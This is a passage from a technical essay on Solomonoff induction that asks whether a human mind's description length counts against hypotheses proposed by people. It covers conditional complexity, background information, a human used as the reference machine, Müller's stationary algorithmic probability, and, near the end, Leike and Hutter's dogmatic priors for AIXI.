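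This result depends heavily on K(H). At the middle estimate of 10¹⁰ bits, the direct program for the town would be shorter than the human route by about 9 × 10⁹ bits. About 900 more towns would close that gap if each added 10⁷ bits to the direct program and 10,000 to the human route. For the law, the direct program is shorter at every estimate of K(H). Even if specifying H took only 10⁵ bits, the guess for a reasoner found by simulating a universe, the law's direct program would be shorter by 96,000 bits.

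The human route can beat the direct program for a hypothesis without making that hypothesis likely. The human route still competes with the coin-flip program, and if the record consists of yes-or-no decisions, it needs at least 600 million of them to match that program. No single town will provide that many, though a long record of many people's affairs might.

### Adding a human changes no complexity

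K(h) is the length of the shortest program of any kind that outputs h, so its definition already covers the human route:

K(h) ≤ min(d, K(H) + g) + a small constant

Adding humans to Solomonoff induction doesn't lower any hypothesis's complexity, because the programs it considers already include ones that simulate humans. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the general theorem behind this. The distribution that assigns 2^(−K(h)) to each hypothesis h is, up to a constant factor, at least as large everywhere as any computable distribution, including q_H.

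The universal prior, however, adds up the weights of all programs for h, and h may have an enormous number of human routes, one for each person who could think of it and each hint that would lead them there. The coding theorem, proved in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), implies that their total weight is at most a constant factor larger than the weight of the shortest program for h. Suppose 1,024 different programs, each 1,000 bits long, all output x. Their weights add up to 2^(−990). The proof constructs a machine that tracks the total weight of each string and assigns shorter addresses to strings with more weight. Here x gets a 991-bit address, and that address plus the machine's description is a program for x. So if the human routes to h have a large total weight, h also has a correspondingly short program.

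The theorem applies to finite objects such as the text of h. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports that the mathematician Péter Gács showed the match is looser for machines that print indefinitely. But the discrepancy is at most about the number of bits needed to write down the complexity itself, which is a few dozen bits for a complexity near 6 × 10⁸.

Averaging many universal priors, including one whose reference machine makes human ideas easy to express, could give humans more influence, but it doesn't create a more powerful kind of predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies such averages as a model of learning from a whole dataset and proves that each is itself an ordinary universal prior for some reference machine. Averaging can change a given hypothesis's weight because it can amount to choosing a different machine.

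"Direct program" is an informal category, and K(h) doesn't depend on where one draws its boundary. A program for the town could contain a few rules about shopping, a full model of English, or a human mind that lacks only a taste in music. The shortest one probably includes only the parts of human psychology that matter to the town. Both of the town's totals in the table are upper bounds on K(h), and K(h) could be well below either.

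When the direct program is shorter, the reason is usually the length of H, not inefficiency in how people pick out ideas. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) states a theorem that makes this precise. If someone draws hypotheses at random from q_H, the average of K(h) is at least the average of g, and exceeds it by at most a constant that depends on the length of a program for q_H. So direct programs for the person's own proposals cannot be shorter than g on average.

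For some individual hypotheses, the direct program is still shorter than the human route. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that an object's shortest program can be shorter than the code its source would suggest only by exploiting regularities in that particular object. A 300-bit program might describe a rule so strange that a person would propose it less than once in 2^2000 attempts. That program would be shorter than the human route even if specifying the person took no bits.

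### Negligible compared with what?

People who call a human's description length, K(H), negligible may be comparing it with the length of the record. K(H) is fixed and the record can grow without limit, so K(H)/n goes to zero as the number of observations, n, increases. If K(H) is 6 × 10⁸ bits, it comes to 0.6 bits per observation after a billion observations and 0.0006 after a trillion. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) makes the same point about codes. When the data are independent draws from a computable source, a single universal code needs only a few more bits per outcome than the best code for that source, and this excess goes to zero as the data accumulate.

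In that sense H's description length is negligible, but so is that of every other finite program, including one that contains a petabyte of random noise. The result requires fixing H before letting the record grow. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about reference machines. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit vanishes as the sequence gets longer, but for a given sequence, the difference in complexity between two machines chosen afterwards can be "literally anything". A limit as n grows therefore doesn't settle whether K(H) is large relative to the record somebody actually has.

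K(H) is 120,000 times the length of the program for the physical law, so it is not negligible compared with a short hypothesis. Even much smaller constants can cause problems. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) criticizes experiments that estimated the complexity of short strings by approximating the universal distribution and applying the coding theorem. The complexities were below about 20 bits, and the experimenters ignored the theorem's unknown constant, which was probably much larger.

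The description length K(H) cancels when one compares two hypotheses that both come through H. Their weights are 2^(−K(H)−g₁) and 2^(−K(H)−g₂), so the odds between them are 2^(g₂−g₁) to 1. If g₁ is 1,000 and g₂ is 1,010, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the first, whether the person takes a megabyte or a petabyte to describe.

Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, rank hypotheses in this way, with a language model in the person's place. They had GPT-4 propose six hypotheses for each of a set of small visual puzzles, in which a solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. In one puzzle, for example, the odd columns move down and the even columns move up. They multiplied each hypothesis's accuracy on the examples by a simplicity score based on L, its length in tokens:

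simplicity = 1 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

The formula does not include the length of GPT-4 itself. Adding it to every L would not change the score, because it would cancel in both differences. Like Solomonoff induction, the formula gives shorter descriptions higher scores, but the score falls linearly with length instead of halving with each extra bit. The longest of the six hypotheses gets zero, however accurate it is.

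Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't universal. If GPT-4 never proposes the right rule, no way of scoring its proposals will recover it. Solomonoff induction avoids this limitation by also including direct programs, but then the description length of H cancels in a comparison of two hypotheses only when the human route is shorter than the direct program for both.

Suppose law A has d = 5,000 and g = 1,000, while law B has d = 4,000 and g = 1,500. Ranking them by g favors A by 500 bits, but the universal prior favors B by 1,000 bits because the human routes to both laws are too long to matter. Ranking by g agrees with the universal prior on two predictions about the town if each has a direct program longer than its human route.

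### Thor against Maxwell

The easiest mistake is to score one hypothesis by one method and its rival by the other. The novelist Robert Heinlein joked that the simplest explanation of anything is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." Yudkowsky replies in *Occam's Razor* that this sentence is short only because the listener already knows what a witch is. Shortening it to a made-up word such as "Fnord" wouldn't make the explanation simpler, because someone would first have to explain the word.

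His main example resembles the rainbow in his dialogue. The Norse thought that an angry god, Thor, threw lightning, while physicists explain it with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. With 400 bits for a sentence about Thor, a mind as long as H to make him work, and the illustrative law's lengths for Maxwell, the comparison looks like this:

| How one scores them | Thor | Maxwell | Ahead before any data |
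|---|---|---|---|
| Both as complete programs | 600,000,400 | 5,000 | Maxwell, by 599,995,400 |
| Both by what one must tell H | 400 | 1,000 | Thor, by 600 |
| Thor by the sentence, Maxwell by the program | 400 | 5,000 | Thor, by 4,600 |

The last row leaves out K(H) for the one hypothesis that needs a mind. Including it would change the result by 600 million bits, although the row appears to show only a modest preference for the simpler story. The middle row is consistent, and measurements could overturn its result. Sixty readings, each 1,024 times as probable under Maxwell's equations as under Thor, would make up the 600-bit difference.

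One commenter on the essay suspects that intelligence without human emotions might have a short mathematical description, which would make an intelligent god fairly probable before any evidence. If such a mind took 10⁵ bits to describe, Thor would still be 95,400 bits behind Maxwell's equations. Another commenter adds that the program must specify a mind that wants lightning to behave exactly as those equations predict. A third objects that the Norse would have done badly in daily life if they had ranked explanations by program length, since their language reflected their surroundings. This objection is a fair defence of the middle row for questions about neighbours and cattle thieves, where every serious explanation involves people.

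A short sentence can leave out the description of the data as well as that of the mind. A forum post, *Occam's Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts*, argues that "god did it" looks simple because of the word "god". A reply points instead to the word "it", which stands for the data. Yudkowsky's essay makes the same objection to the witch explanation. To explain the sequence 0101010101, her accuser has to say that she made it come out as 0101010101, so the accusation is a "useless prologue" to a full statement of the data. A commenter objected that a witch would be more likely to produce a neat pattern than a random one. Yudkowsky answered that one could then send the program for the pattern and leave out the witch.

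The opposite mistake is to add K(H) to only one of two explanations that both need a person. Suppose a letter has gone missing from the town hall, and either a clerk misfiled it or the mayor's nephew stole it. Both explanations involve a human mind, and the program needs to specify how people think only once, so the 600 million bits count equally against both. Someone who added them only to the theft, because it involves scheming, might conclude that no realistic amount of evidence could show that the nephew stole the letter.

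## Does knowledge already in hand remove the cost?

Anyone who wonders whether the clerk or the nephew took the letter already had a good model of people long before the letter went missing. We can account for this in Solomonoff induction by treating the model as background information b, which programs can read without adding to their length. The human route to a hypothesis h then takes K(H|b) + g bits instead of K(H) + g.

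K(H|b) may be tiny. If b is a petabyte long and contains a program for H, 53 bits are enough to say where that program starts, and a complete instruction to find and run it might take 100. This can reverse the comparison with a direct program. The direct program for the illustrative law of physics, at 5,000 bits, was almost 600 million bits shorter than a human route that had to specify H. With H in b, the human route takes 1,100 bits (100 to find and run H, and 1,000 to pick out the law) and is shorter by 3,900. (The direct program may read b too, so if b also contains a physics textbook, the equations might be only an address away.)

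### Where the bits go

Calling H background doesn't shorten the description of everything involved. The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact:

K(b, h) = K(b) + K(h|b)

The left side is the length of the shortest program that outputs both b and h. The two sides differ by at most roughly the number of bits needed to write down K(b), which is about 30 when K(b) is 6 × 10⁸.

A program for b followed by a program that turns b into h is a program for both, so the left side of the rule can't be much larger than the right. It also can't be much smaller, which follows from the coding theorem. For a fixed b, the weights 2^(−K(b,h)) summed over all h come to at most a constant times 2^(−K(b)). Dividing each weight by 2^(−K(b)) gives weights for h whose sum is at most a constant. By the coding theorem, such weights correspond to programs, so given b and the number K(b), some program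 for h has a length of about K(b, h) − K(b).

With b consisting of H alone, the two examples from before look like this:

| | The law | The town |
|---|---|---|
| Human route from nothing | 600,001,000 | 600,010,000 |
| Describing the background, K(b) | 600,000,000 | 600,000,000 |
| Human route given b | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| Sum of the last two | 600,001,100 | 600,010,100 |

The sums exceed the original totals by the 100 bits allowed for finding and running H. Two scientists who both have b can still ignore K(b) when they compare laws. But someone who asks how far Solomonoff induction, starting from nothing, can fall behind a human has to count those 600 million bits.

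The chain rule also limits how much any background can help. A program that outputs both b and H can easily output H alone, so, up to the same small error,

K(H|b) ≥ K(H) − K(b)

Background information can't shorten the description of a person by more than its own complexity. An English speaker's knowledge of the language, at 1.25 × 10⁷ bits, would take about 0.1% off the middle estimate of 10¹⁰ bits. Size alone doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even a library of every possible book would be useless as background.

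### One more mind

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Ashley's point about Abraham Lincoln amounts to a claim that Jehovah's conditional complexity is small once a reasoner has had to model people to explain the data. Blaine, who defends Solomonoff induction, says he may have to retreat from the example. But he counts the reuse of code as a point in the method's favour and still maintains that the optics of the rainbow is a simple program.

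Some invented lengths show how much he concedes. Every serious program has to predict the whole record, including the people in it, so suppose each contains the same human model of 600 million bits. The optics adds 5,000 bits, and turning the general model into Jehovah adds 20,000, or about a page of text. The Jehovah program is then 15,000 bits longer than the optics program, instead of nearly 600 million. If describing Jehovah took only 400 bits, his program would be the shorter one and would be favored until someone measured a rainbow. The comparison now depends on the length of the modification and on how well each program predicts rainbows, rather than on the size of a mind.

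Blaine uses a similar principle to defend galaxies. When someone first suggested that certain hazy patches in the sky were huge collections of distant stars, critics invoked Occam's razor against all those extra stars. Ashley answers that the razor applies to the types of thing a theory proposes, not to how many there are of each, and stars were already a known type.

Lincoln fits this pattern better than Jehovah. A model that grows people by ordinary biology can add Lincoln by specifying when and where he lived and what he was like. Jehovah has no brain, so if the model in b works by simulating neurons, a program for Jehovah must separate the thinking from the neurons and then connect it to the weather. Ashley describes her explanations as having modular parts, so that a line of code for a mother suggests another for a father. A human model is easy to reuse only if the parts a new hypothesis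 needs can be separated from the rest.

### From people in the data to a person with ideas

The same difficulty applies to a hypothesis generator. A record containing many people favours programs that predict what people do, but H has to propose explanations of new data. To turn a predictor of people into H, a program must pick out one simulated person and add the room and the code around her.

If the predictor already simulates people in detail, most of the extra code needed to use one as a hypothesis generator is for passing data in and out. The guess for a researcher in a simulated universe was ten kilobytes of such code, which seems reasonable here too. But a predictor can do well with a much less detailed model of people. It can learn that mathematicians often say "lemma" without being able to prove one, and on a short record such a shallow model may do better than a detailed simulation.

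| What b contains | What the program must still specify | K(H\|b), roughly |
|---|---|---|
| H, ready to run | Where H starts | 100 |
| A detailed simulation of a town | Which person to use, and how to pass data in and out | 10⁵ |
| A human genome | An egg, an upbringing, a lifetime's learning and the room | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Nothing about people | All of it | 10¹⁰ |

People cross the gap in the opposite direction. Ashley remarks that she didn't have to learn to model others from scratch, because she could observe herself and use parts of her own brain to imitate theirs. She starts with a generator and gets a model of other people, m, for little more. The chain rule implies that the saving is the same both ways:

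K(m) − K(m|H) = K(H) − K(H|m)

up to small errors, because both sides equal K(m) + K(H) − K(m, H). If H supplies nearly everything in m, the left side is close to K(m), and having m first saves only that many bits on H. With a 10⁹-bit model of how people behave and a 10¹⁰-bit generator, 9 × 10⁹ bits would still be missing.

### An information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the "constants" in Solomonoff induction's guarantee become large when it is compared with a specialized method that exploits background information. They therefore reformulate Solomonoff induction so that it can use this information too.

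The paper argues that experience alone can't tell anyone how to predict. Success on earlier problems can't justify preferring one rule over another when both fit the present data, because the sequence of problems must itself be predicted, and as many of its possible continuations favour one next problem as another. A reasoner therefore needs some preference before seeing the data. The paper bases this preference on accessibility, counting a predictor as simple if a short instruction can reach it from what the reasoner already has.

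Its four pointers to *Hamlet* show how far the length of an instruction can vary. At 8 bits a character, they come to roughly the following:

| Pointer | Bits | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 1,400,000 | Nothing more |
| A compressed file | 600,000 | A program to decompress it |
| A download command | 224 | A Unix command line and the internet |
| The words "Text of Hamlet" | 112 | The play in memory, or a known place to find it |

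Ebtekar and colleagues call everything available to a reasoner its information vantage point. Their running example is an AI program on a computer with a command line and a network connection. The program can fetch a published language model with a short command, so it can describe Llama 2's weights in a few hundred bits instead of 1.1 × 10¹¹. Nobody has put a runnable human mind online, so the program can't shorten the description of a human in the same way.

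To formalize this, they give the reference machine U an extra input tape, called an oracle, which holds the background information q. U reads its program from a second tape, uses a third as working memory and writes its output on a fourth, which it can't erase. M^q(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when the oracle holds q and the program's bits come from coin flips. M^q is a universal prior for someone who already has q. If q contains an interpreter for a more convenient language, a program can use that language by giving the interpreter's address in q.

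### What a better predictor has to contain

Let p be the code of a rival predictor, such as H. The algorithmic mutual information between p and the data x, given q, is the number of bits of log loss the inductor would save on x if it could read p as well as q:

MI^q(p : x) = (loss with q) − (loss with p and q)

The main theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues bounds the inductor's regret by this quantity, up to a constant that depends only on U:

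(loss with q) − (loss of the rival) ≤ MI^q(p : x)

The proof compares an inductor that has q with one that has p. The inductor with p can run it, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. The loss with q minus the loss with p equals the reduction from adding p to q, minus the reduction from adding q to p. The second reduction can't be much below zero, because a program can ignore a tape it doesn't need, so leaving it out gives the bound. Suppose the inductor loses 10,000 bits with q, 9,000 with p and 8,500 with both. Then adding p to q reduces the loss by 1,500 bits, adding q to p reduces it by 500, and the rival can be ahead of the inductor with q by at most about 1,000.

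When H is the rival, this can be much smaller than K(H). Describing a copy of Terence Tao takes 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, but most of the accidents in his wiring have nothing to do with the data, so they add nothing to the mutual information. Ebtekar and colleagues give the extreme case of a predictor whose code includes an infinite string of random bits. Its complexity is infinite, but its mutual information with the data is small. Filling in a brain's accidental details with the digits of π had a similar effect.

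The theorem is almost true by definition, because the mutual information measures how much p helps. Nobody can calculate that information for a person. The theorem is more informative when combined with a second result. If a designer with q writes a predictor using r bits of new code and any amount of randomness, the predictor's mutual information with the data is on average at most r bits plus a constant. The chance of exceeding that limit by k bits is at most 2^(−k). So she can't expect to beat an inductor with the same q by much more than the length of the code she adds.

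For a human designer, this argument works only if q includes her brain. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that all physical processes are computable, so her thinking follows some algorithm. They treat that algorithm as already accessible from her vantage point, which is why r is small. Treating it as accessible is reasonable if she wants to know whether she could improve on an inductor that has everything she has, including her own mind. It isn't justified when q is a snapshot of the web, which doesn't contain her brain. Then r would have to include whatever the snapshot leaves out, and the limit on her advantage rises towards K(H|q).

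A more familiar guarantee bounds the regret by the complexity, given q, of the computable process assumed to generate the data. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this too but consider it weak. Knowing a lot limits which rival predictors anyone can build, but it doesn't make the rest of the world simple.

### A library or a history

Rathmanner and Hutter treat prior knowledge as earlier data. Someone who has drawn ten black balls from an urn has the same beliefs whether she describes herself as ten balls into an experiment, having changed her mind, or as starting a new experiment with a prior that favours black. On this view, only a reasoner who has observed nothing needs an objective prior, and all others start from what they concluded from earlier data.

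Earlier data can also teach a reasoner a model with a long description. The inductor then incurs the description length gradually, as log loss on the data it learns from. Rathmanner and Hutter describe an image with a complexity of about 10⁶ bits that repeats forever. At the start, the bound on total prediction error is around a million. After one copy, the bound on future error is close to zero, because it depends on K(μ|x) + K(n), where μ is the process generating the data, x is the data so far and n is the number of observations. Years of observations of people could similarly lower the bound when predictions require a model of people, if those observations contain enough information to determine one.

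However, Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same history can lead to different predictions when it is on an oracle tape than when it is earlier data. If an inductor has predicted a run of n zeros one at a time, its probability for a 1 approaches zero as n grows. If it instead starts afresh with the zeros on its oracle tape, its probability for a 1 never falls below some fixed positive level, however long the run, because no program has gained weight by predicting the zeros, even though the inductor can copy them.

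Ashley's argument about Lincoln relies on people having been in the data. A library of novels and newspapers on the oracle tape favours programs that contain people only by making human minds easy to describe, which shortens those programs. Years of data about real people favour them in another way, because programs without people have predicted that data less well and lost bits.

Starting afresh limits the loss on each new subject, but the bound on the total loss grows with the number of subjects. If getting from b to H takes 10⁵ bits, a hundred fresh starts could lose 10⁷ bits, while an inductor that carries its weights forward loses the 10⁵ only once. Carrying weights forward also loses bits when a long pattern breaks. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, an inductor that has seen n ones gives a zero a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), so a break is less surprising after 1,000,000 ones than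 after 982,093. Even after 982,093 ones, the inductor loses only 20 or 30 bits.

### Who decides what counts?

Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that which observations count as evidence is debatable, since any of them may turn out to be relevant. In the command-line example of Ebtekar and colleagues, an engineer alone decides which files the AI can reach. She can share everything she has but can't create further information about the future. Comparing her choice with every program she might have typed would be useless, because one of those programs contains tomorrow's data. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore compare it only with what a small program could reach from her vantage point.

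The answer also depends on the date. Ebtekar and colleagues consider what unlimited computation could have derived in 1960. In principle, it could have produced much of today's software, and they suggest that even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind most language models. But no amount of computation in 1960 would have supplied the unpredictable turns of later culture and politics, or the readings of telescopes that nobody had built. For a human mind, the date can be pushed back much further, to before life began. Background information at that time would have reduced K(H) by little more than the laws of physics do, whereas a person deciding what to believe today already has a working human brain.

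To make different backgrounds comparable, Ebtekar and colleagues propose that everyone agree on one simple reference computer, U, and put their own knowledge and preferred languages in q. The constants in the theorems then depend only on U, and a suitable choice of U keeps them small. If people share three machines, q can begin with interpreters for all three, and a program selects one with a short pointer. This doesn't make anyone's background neutral, because building a finite q into U would give an ordinary reference machine with exactly the same predictions. Two people with different backgrounds are therefore in effect using different machines. Keeping q separate makes that difference explicit. One person's advantage over another on some data is at most what her q would add to the other's, up to a constant.

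Whoever chooses b has to do so before seeing the data that will test the hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter explain why a theory invented to fit old evidence E is normally penalised for its length. A program that merely stores E has to be about K(E) bits long, and the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to save an Earth-centred system similarly lengthened its description. This penalty disappears if b also contains E. If the planetary tables are in b, a program of about 100 bits can fit them perfectly by copying them out. A person in b who has already studied the tables causes the same problem. K(H|b) is tiny, and g may be tiny too because she has had time to find a theory that fits. But the theory's agreement with the tables can't count in its favour a second time.

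## What happens if the human is the reference machine?

Treating a human mind as background amounts to using a different reference machine. In the extreme case, the machine is a person. She sits in an empty room with an endless notebook and unlimited time, reads instructions in English, and writes out a string of observations.

This arrangement can be a universal machine if her thinking is computable and she obeys the instruction "Run the following program:" without mistakes, whatever program comes next. As before, the room restarts a saved copy of her before each step so that she doesn't tire. The instructions also have to form a prefix-free code, which they do if she asks for one bit at a time and stops once she has what she needs. An instruction that makes no sense to her counts as a program that stalls.

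### Cheap one way, expensive the other

Call the human machine B and a plain machine U. To make B behave like U, one starts the message with "Run the following program:", which has 26 characters, or 208 bits at 8 bits each. (If she has never heard of U, a page of rules adds about 20,000 bits.) To make U behave like B, one has to supply the whole person. With the 600 million bits used in earlier examples, the two translation constants give

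K_B(x) ≤ K_U(x) + 208

K_U(x) ≤ K_B(x) + 600,000,000

So the shortest description of anything is at most 208 bits longer on B than on U, and for some things it can be hundreds of millions of bits shorter. Similarly, on any data, using B for induction adds at most about 208 bits of log loss compared with using U, while using U instead of B can add 600 million.

The earlier examples show who gains (the first row supposes that the instruction is "Flip a coin."):

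| Hypothesis | Bits on the plain machine | Bits on the human machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 5 | 96 |
| The physical law | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| The town's affairs | 600,010,000 | 10,000 |

Anyone can build a lopsided pair like this around any string. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a natural machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million coin flips. He defines a second machine, U_bad, that prints s when its input is 0 and passes the rest of the input to U_nice when the first bit is 1. U_bad is universal and needs only one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million extra bits to imitate U_bad. The probability of s is about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice and more than a half on U_bad.

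The human machine has the same structure, with a person in place of s. A person is far more useful for prediction than a million coin flips, but the definition of a universal machine doesn't take usefulness into account.

### The witch at the end of the street

Heinlein's joke about the witch becomes a serious problem when the reference machine is a human. "The woman at the end of the street is a witch; she did it." takes 464 bits at 8 bits per character, and it needs no added description of a mind because the machine already has one. The sentence therefore looks like one of the simplest hypotheses available.

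But as with the sequence 0101010101, the sentence leaves out the data. The instruction must also specify what the witch did, in enough detail for the person to write down what an onlooker would have seen. Suppose that one morning none of the cows in a village gives milk.

| Instruction | Bits |
|---|---|
| "No cow gave milk." | 136 |
| "A witch dried up every cow." | 216 |
| "A sickness dried up every cow." | 240 |
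| "The woman at the end of the street is a witch; she dried up every cow." | 560 |

The bare statement is the shortest description of this one morning. Adding a cause is worth the extra length only if it also helps to predict later mornings. The witch is favored over the sickness by 24 bits, or about 17 million to one, only because "witch" has three fewer letters than "sickness", and English spelling is a poor measure of plausibility.

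For a long record, "Use your own judgement." is a better instruction. It is 184 bits long and is needed only once. Suppose the person expects a village-wide failure of milk once in 10,000 mornings, and it happens ten times in 100,000. Her log loss is about 133 bits on the ten bad mornings and 14 on all the others. Adding the instruction brings the total to about 330 bits. Ten separate statements that no cow gave milk would take 1,360 bits, even without identifying the mornings. A short program with the right frequency would do as well on the cows, but the same 184-bit instruction also works for the village's weddings, debts and weather.

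Under that instruction, witchcraft gets the probability that the person in the room would give it. A vet would hardly consider it, but a witch-hunting magistrate from 1600 might consider it first.

Much of any real record is data that a witch hypothesis doesn't help predict. In a video of someone walking through a building, most of the bits come from walls and doors that look slightly different in each frame, and a hypothesis about the building's shape predicts them far better than one about spells. No choice of machine shortens typical random noise, or predicts a simple random source better on average than the source's own probabilities. The witch hypothesis does best on rare, striking events that have a brief description and no better explanation. A reasoner with limited time may therefore settle on magic because it hasn't found the real cause, whereas Solomonoff induction considers every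 program and would find the cause if a short program expressed it.

### Counting the evidence twice

A reference machine is supposed to supply a prior, but a human brain has already learned from a great deal of data. On the human machine, "infection" is a short instruction partly because generations of physicians found that the idea fitted their records and taught it to the person now serving as the machine.

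Suppose old medical records favour infection over bad air by 20 bits as the cause of a disease, and the person's education has made infection 20 bits shorter to explain to her. The machine then starts with odds of about a million to one for infection. If the inductor's data include the same medical records, they add their 20 bits again, and the odds rise to about a trillion to one. New evidence for bad air would then have to overcome 40 bits instead of the correct 20.

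Leaving the data she has already learned from out of the record prevents this. That is enough for pure prediction, but the old records, such as the planetary tables, can then no longer be used to test what she learned from them.

Starting from a brain causes more trouble in updateless decision theory, which chooses whole policies by how well they do across all possible worlds, weighted by a prior that never changes. In counterfactual mugging, a standard puzzle for the theory, a stranger tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks you for $100, and on heads he pays you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. But if the prior comes from a brain that has already seen tails, it gives almost no weight to the worlds with heads, so refusing is the better policy under the same theory.

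A reference machine with a human built into it favours human ideas because someone put the human there, just as a machine that runs Python favours whatever Python expresses briefly. This more basic objection counts against the human machine only if some other machine is a better choice of reference.

### Looking for a natural machine

Most authors don't look for a non-arbitrary reference machine. *Law without law* (2017) describes the usual procedure, which is to fix an arbitrary universal machine and define everything by it, on the grounds that switching machines changes description lengths by at most a constant. Choosing the machine with the shortest description doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because the length of a description depends on the machine used to measure it. The word "yourself" describes B to B in 64 bits, while describing B on U takes 600 million bits. Using each machine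 to select the next one doesn't help either, because a designer can build any machine to give itself a very short code.

Müller tried to let all the machines judge one another. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, as U_bad is. Feed a universal machine a single bit, and from then on it behaves like some other machine, which may or may not be universal. His random walk moves from each universal machine to one that it turns into, with a coin flip whenever both bits lead to universal machines. From U_bad, the bit 0 leads to a machine that can only print s, so the walk must take the bit 1 and arrive at U_nice. The way back takes about a million particular bits. In the long run the walk should spend its time at natural machines, and the share of time μ(U) spent at each machine U would satisfy

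μ(U) = Σ_V μ(V) P_V(U)

where P_V(U) is the probability of moving from V to U. Averaging the machines' probabilities for a string, with μ as the weights, would then give a probability that depends on no particular machine.

The approach fails because no such μ exists for the set of all universal machines. Müller proves this with an infinite chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M_i reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). The probability of moving from M_i to M_(i+1) is 1 − 2^(−i), which starts at one half and quickly approaches 1. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of never returning. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

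Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares. In Müller's example, a certain word in the input resets every machine to one chosen machine, so the result depends on which word and machine are chosen. Even if the method had worked in general, it might not have settled the case of the human. Müller proves that where the shares exist, the ratio between two of them lies within limits set by the translation constants. For B and U, those limits would allow B's share to be anything from 2^(−600,000,000) to 2^208 times U's.

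Müller also gives a more general reason for pessimism. Given any acceptable set of machines, we can swap some of their outputs, so that any program that printed a million zeros now prints the random string s, and vice versa. The altered machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so any test based on imitation accepts both sets, even though s is simple in one and complex in the other. He expects every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine to face this problem, because the swap amounts to renaming the things that the strings describe. The argument is strong against purely mathematical tests, but it leaves open whether facts about the world could favour one naming over another.

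The machine's input doesn't have to come from fair coin flips either. In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Sterkenburg (2017) proves that other computable sources, such as a biased coin, yield the same class of universal priors if the machines can vary to suit the source. Any computable source works as long as it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

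*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it, and a device of volume V gets a prior weight proportional to e^(−λV). This removes the need to choose a programming language. Özkural also expects many of the theory's arbitrary constants to disappear, because physical parts can interact without extra code to connect them.

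Two other choices replace them: the measure and the value of λ. Özkural offers six more measures, based on energy or on energy multiplied by time. He calls 1 the unbiased choice for λ and favours Planck units, though he allows that there may be physical reasons for a smaller value. A cubic micrometre, about the size of a bacterium, is about 2 × 10⁸⁶ in those units. With λ at 1, making a device larger by that amount would multiply its weight by e^(−2×10⁸⁶), and a petabyte of data could never make up the difference. λ would have to be far smaller, and its value would determine how much evidence it takes to justify a bigger device.

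Özkural himself points out that the universe is the lowest-level computer, that science has no complete description of it, and that human-scale problems would be infeasible without prior knowledge. He would keep that knowledge in a separate memory bank. A human mind would then be stored in the memory bank, and its 600 million bits would again count as background knowledge.

He also reports that Solomonoff once found an objective universal device and dismissed it because it contained no prior information. In *Algorithmic Probability*, Solomonoff (2009) recalls that he long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw. He came to regard it as desirable because every statistician brings some information to a problem before seeing the data, and in his theory the reference machine carries that information. He thinks most machines that anyone would consider give similar description lengths,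 but that with small samples the differences can change the results considerably.

On this view, a human is a legitimate reference machine, and the right one for someone who knows what that human knows. Two people with different educations will then have different priors, and neither prior will be a mathematical mistake.

### How long does a bad choice last?

If anyone may choose any machine, a crank can choose one that supports his theory. The answer given in Yudkowsky's dialogue is that he would have to show people the machine, and they would easily see that it was rigged. Ashley, one of the speakers, designs such a machine, called blind-diag. Given the code 0, it always predicts a 1 with 99 per cent probability, whatever the data. Given the code 10, it runs itself, so its designer can claim that it is simple by its own standard.

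If the data are half ones and half zeros, the blind rule soon loses its advantage. Since blind-diag is universal, it has some code for Laplace's rule of succession, which Blaine supposes is 200 bits long. The blind rule assigns each 1 nearly twice the probability that Laplace's rule does, gaining about 1 bit, but assigns each 0 one-fiftieth as much, losing 5.6 bits. It falls behind by an average of 2.3 bits per item, so its head start of 199 bits is gone after about 86 items (Blaine rounds this to 100), or under two seconds at 60 items a second.

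To sustain the delusion, a machine must give extremely long descriptions to every better hypothesis and to every machine on which a better hypothesis would be short. Ashley calls this machine obstinate-diag. Even if it needs two billion bits to express a fair coin, the blind rule will lose to the coin after about 900 million items, or less than six months. Low starting probabilities for all its rivals protect a false belief much more than a high starting probability of its own.

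By this standard the human machine is very safe for prediction. It can run any program for the plain machine with another 208 bits, so the person's prejudices, such as her beliefs about witches, can't add more than about 208 bits to the inductor's total loss. The plain machine is slower to learn about people, since it may take 600 million bits to reach the human's ideas on it. But Blaine's own suggestion for a reasonable machine is one with few moving parts under our laws of physics, which would exclude a brain with a hundred trillion synapses.

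Data correct a predictor because the next observation arrives whatever it predicted, but an agent that acts may never see the observation that would correct it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an ideal agent that uses a universal prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any fixed rule of behaviour, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that is ordinary as long as the agent obeys the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it.

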